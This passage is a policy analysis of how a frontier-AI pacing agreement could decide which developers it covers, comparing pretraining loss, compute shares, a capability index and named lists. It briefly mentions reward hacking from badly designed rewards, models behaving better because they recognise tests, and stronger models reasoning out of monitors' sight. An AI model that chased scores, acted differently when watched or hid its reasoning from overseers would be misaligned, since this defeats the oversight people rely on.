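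The table also shows why two companies can't directly compare their figures: each measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Even Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale, so a limit of 0.70 applied to both companies' published numbers would already have ruled out every Claude model. A shared limit would need a shared test set and a unit such as loss per byte of text, because developers divide text into tokens differently. The test set would have to stay secret so that nobody could train on it, and evaluators would need access to base models, which companies rarely give outsiders.

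Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to manipulate. Near the end of pretraining, developers normally reduce the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters, which lowers the loss noticeably. A developer close to the limit could change how it does this, or train the model partly on a different objective, and report a higher loss at almost no cost and without ending up with a worse product. Making a finished model look worse on many benchmarks is harder, because the company must either sell a weaker product or deceive its auditors.

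He also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or break rules. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67 (lower is better).

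That is weak evidence for a large claim. The four models differ in more than the strength of their pretraining, and Kaplan himself cautions, according to IT之家, that models are becoming more aware of when they are being tested. Fable 5.2 was the most aware of the four, which may partly explain its good behavior. Kaplan also accepts OpenAI's concern that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. It isn't clear which danger is greater, but a limit on loss would probably need to be paired with a limit on reinforcement learning.

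### A capability index

Kaplan would rather combine several measures: a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside each company would check them.

In the method behind the ECI, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and a model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

**Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))**

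A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Scores level off near 100% for much more capable models, which makes it hard to tell how much better they are, so the index's maintainers have to keep adding harder benchmarks.

Epoch AI warns that an ECI score is meaningful only when compared with other models' scores. A threshold of 150 would therefore work only if the scale stayed fixed for years. A relative threshold, such as within 10 points of the highest score, is easier to maintain. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, so a model 10 points behind could complete tasks about a quarter as long.

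Everyone would also have to use the same version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the index, Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks and is not directly comparable with the public one. The two versions give o1 nearly the same score, 142.5 and 142.7, but Fable 5.1 scores about 10 points higher on Anthropic's. A rule for models above 170 would have covered Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's version but not on the public one.

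The index's biggest weakness as a membership test is timing. A developer can't know its score until it has trained the model, and outsiders can't measure a model the company keeps to itself. Anthropic's best internal model in November was 6.9 points ahead of its best public one. The AI Futures Project recommends that evaluators test internal models and keep some benchmarks private so that developers can't train for them.

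A regulator could, however, use an index to see when a threshold needs an early revision. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Real data would be messier, but most legislatures take longer than that to act.

The project also suggests a rule that doesn't require measuring capability. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Epoch AI measured the ECI's recent growth at 14 points a year, and at that pace those models would be about 10 points behind the newest ones. The cutoff would move forward automatically and require only the date a model finished training, although evaluators would have to judge which uses count as AI research. The rule limits what a company does, so an agreement would still have to define which companies it applies to.

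### A list of names

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from 29 September 2026, avoids measurement by naming its members. The signatories are President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The accord also defines a group of developers without using a number. It calls for controls at "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but only the six signatory companies commit themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the signatories as the leaders of every major American lab, but they don't include Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop their own models,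 or startups like Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. No Chinese developer signed.

Reports of the accord describe no procedure for joining. Another company could presumably adopt the same controls and ask the White House to add its signature. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the accord, and promised to appoint someone to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The committee or the appointee could decide on new members. An agreement with real obligations would need a firmer rule, such as admitting any company that accepts the terms, or adding companies automatically when they reach a certain size.

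A list of named companies is quick to write, and a company can't get itself removed by making a training run smaller. But the list goes out of date as the industry changes. In early 2023, a list of leading developers would probably not have included xAI, which did not yet exist, or DeepSeek. A list also gives a lot of power to whoever keeps it. The AI Futures Project points out that a slowdown based on compute would apply to all frontier companies equally, so a government could not use it to punish one it disliked.

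The accord has avoided fights over membership partly because membership has so few consequences. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the outside auditors. The companies could still use it to agree on stricter terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that they discuss perplexity as part of their promise to develop common standards.

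### How the measures compare

| Measure | Known before training | Checkable from outside | Tracks capability | Hard to game | Keeps the group small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per model, on a schedule | Yes | Partly, through cloud and chip records | Weakly | No | Only if the threshold rises |
| FLOP relative to the largest run | If someone publishes the threshold | Partly | Weakly | No | Usually |
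| Total compute, as a share of the world's | Yes | Mostly | Fairly well | Mostly | Yes |
| Research spending | Yes | With audited accounts | Fairly well | Partly | Yes, if it keeps up with costs |
| Revenue | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Mostly | Yes |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly | Only with access to base models | Well within a company, badly between companies | No | Only if the limit moves |
| Capability index, relative to the record | No | For released models | Best | Mostly, with private tests | Usually |
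| List of names | Yes | Yes | Only when new | Yes, except by lobbying | Yes |

Total compute has the fewest serious faults. Its main weakness is that it misses efficient developers. A capability index is good at finding them, but its main drawback is that it comes too late, whereas total compute is available early.

### Who changes the number

Every measure except a fixed list needs someone to update it, and the procedure can matter as much as the measure.

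The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP through a delegated act, which amends a detail of the law without reopening the rest. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the change. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. Lawmakers gave the Commission this power because they expected algorithms and hardware to improve.

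California gives its officials less power. Starting in 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions in SB 53 every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The threshold could therefore stay at 10²⁶ FLOP for years after the department recommends changing it.

US federal agencies fall in between. An agency normally publishes a draft rule, invites comments and responds to them, which often takes a year or more. Companies can then challenge the rule in court. Export controls are largely exempt from this process, so the Bureau of Industry and Security could bring chip rules into force within days and restrict the H20 by letter. But officials can also easily reverse a decision that needs no public process, as they did with the H20.

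States acting by consensus are usually the slowest to update a threshold. After members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to one increase in the computer threshold, the United States took a year to carry it out. Any member can also block a change to the common list, and Russia, which is a member, has reportedly blocked many updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Updates to an agreement between the United States and China could stall in the same way.

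It is therefore important what happens to the threshold when members don't agree. If a FLOP threshold stays fixed until everyone agrees to change it, a member that benefits from the outdated number can block an update. If the threshold lapses without renewal, that member can end the whole agreement by waiting. A formula that keeps updating until everyone agrees to stop it is harder to sabotage, although a bad formula would be equally hard to remove.

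### A combined rule

A rule for a pacing agreement could use total compute and a capability index together:

1. A developer is covered if it uses at least 2% of the world's AI computing capacity for its own frontier work, or if its best model scores within 10 points of the record on a shared capability index.
2. Any developer that uses at least 0.25% of the world's capacity must let evaluators test its unreleased models.
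3. A covered developer leaves the group only after it has failed both tests for a year.
4. An independent panel recalculates both tests every six months. It can add a developer by name if it publishes its reasons, and the developer can appeal.
5. The percentages and the 10-point margin stay in force until the members replace them. Each year the panel reports whether they still identify the developers that need to slow down.

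At the end of 2025, 2% was about 400,000 H100-equivalents and 0.25% was about 50,000. A company with 50,000 could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months, so the lower threshold should cover most companies that might privately have a strong model. The one-year wait in the third clause stops a company from leaving the group by renting out a data centre just before the count.

The table applies the rule to leading developers. It uses Epoch AI's compute estimates for the end of 2025 and the public ECI record as of September 2026, which was GPT-6 Astra's score of 166. The gaps for Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are based on their August scores, so newer models will have changed some of these gaps.

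| Developer | Share of world AI compute | Points behind the record | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 12% | 9–11 | Yes, by compute |
| OpenAI | 8–9% | 0 | Yes, by both tests |
| Meta | about 6% | about 11 | Yes, by compute |
| Anthropic | 5% or more | about 2 | Yes, by both tests |
| xAI | 3–3.5% | 9–11 | Yes, by compute |
| Moonshot AI | probably under 2% | about 9 | Yes, by capability |
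| DeepSeek | probably under 2% | about 11 | No, narrowly |
| Safe Superintelligence | unknown | no public model | Depends on the evaluators |

The group has the same six members as the White House accord, except that Moonshot replaces Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon own enough chips to qualify, but they rent many of them to other developers, and an auditor would have to find out how many their own model teams use.

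DeepSeek's exclusion is not very meaningful because ECI scores are uncertain by two or three points, so the panel could reasonably add it by name. The size of the margin matters more. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, which is 7 or 8 points at the recent pace. A margin of 5 points would probably exclude all of them, while a margin of 15 would include several.

The group would also grow if the agreement worked. Suppose the six members stopped improving their models and a developer 17 points behind kept gaining 14 points a year. It would come within 10 points of the record after six months, and the rule would then require it to slow down too. This is better for a pacing agreement than ignoring the newcomer, but the members would need enough evaluators for a larger group.

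Moonshot would be the hardest member to bring in. The US government could impose the rule on the other five by law, but it has no such power over a company in Beijing. It could restrict Moonshot's access to American chips and cloud services, or negotiate with the Chinese government, which would presumably ask what the American companies were giving up in return.
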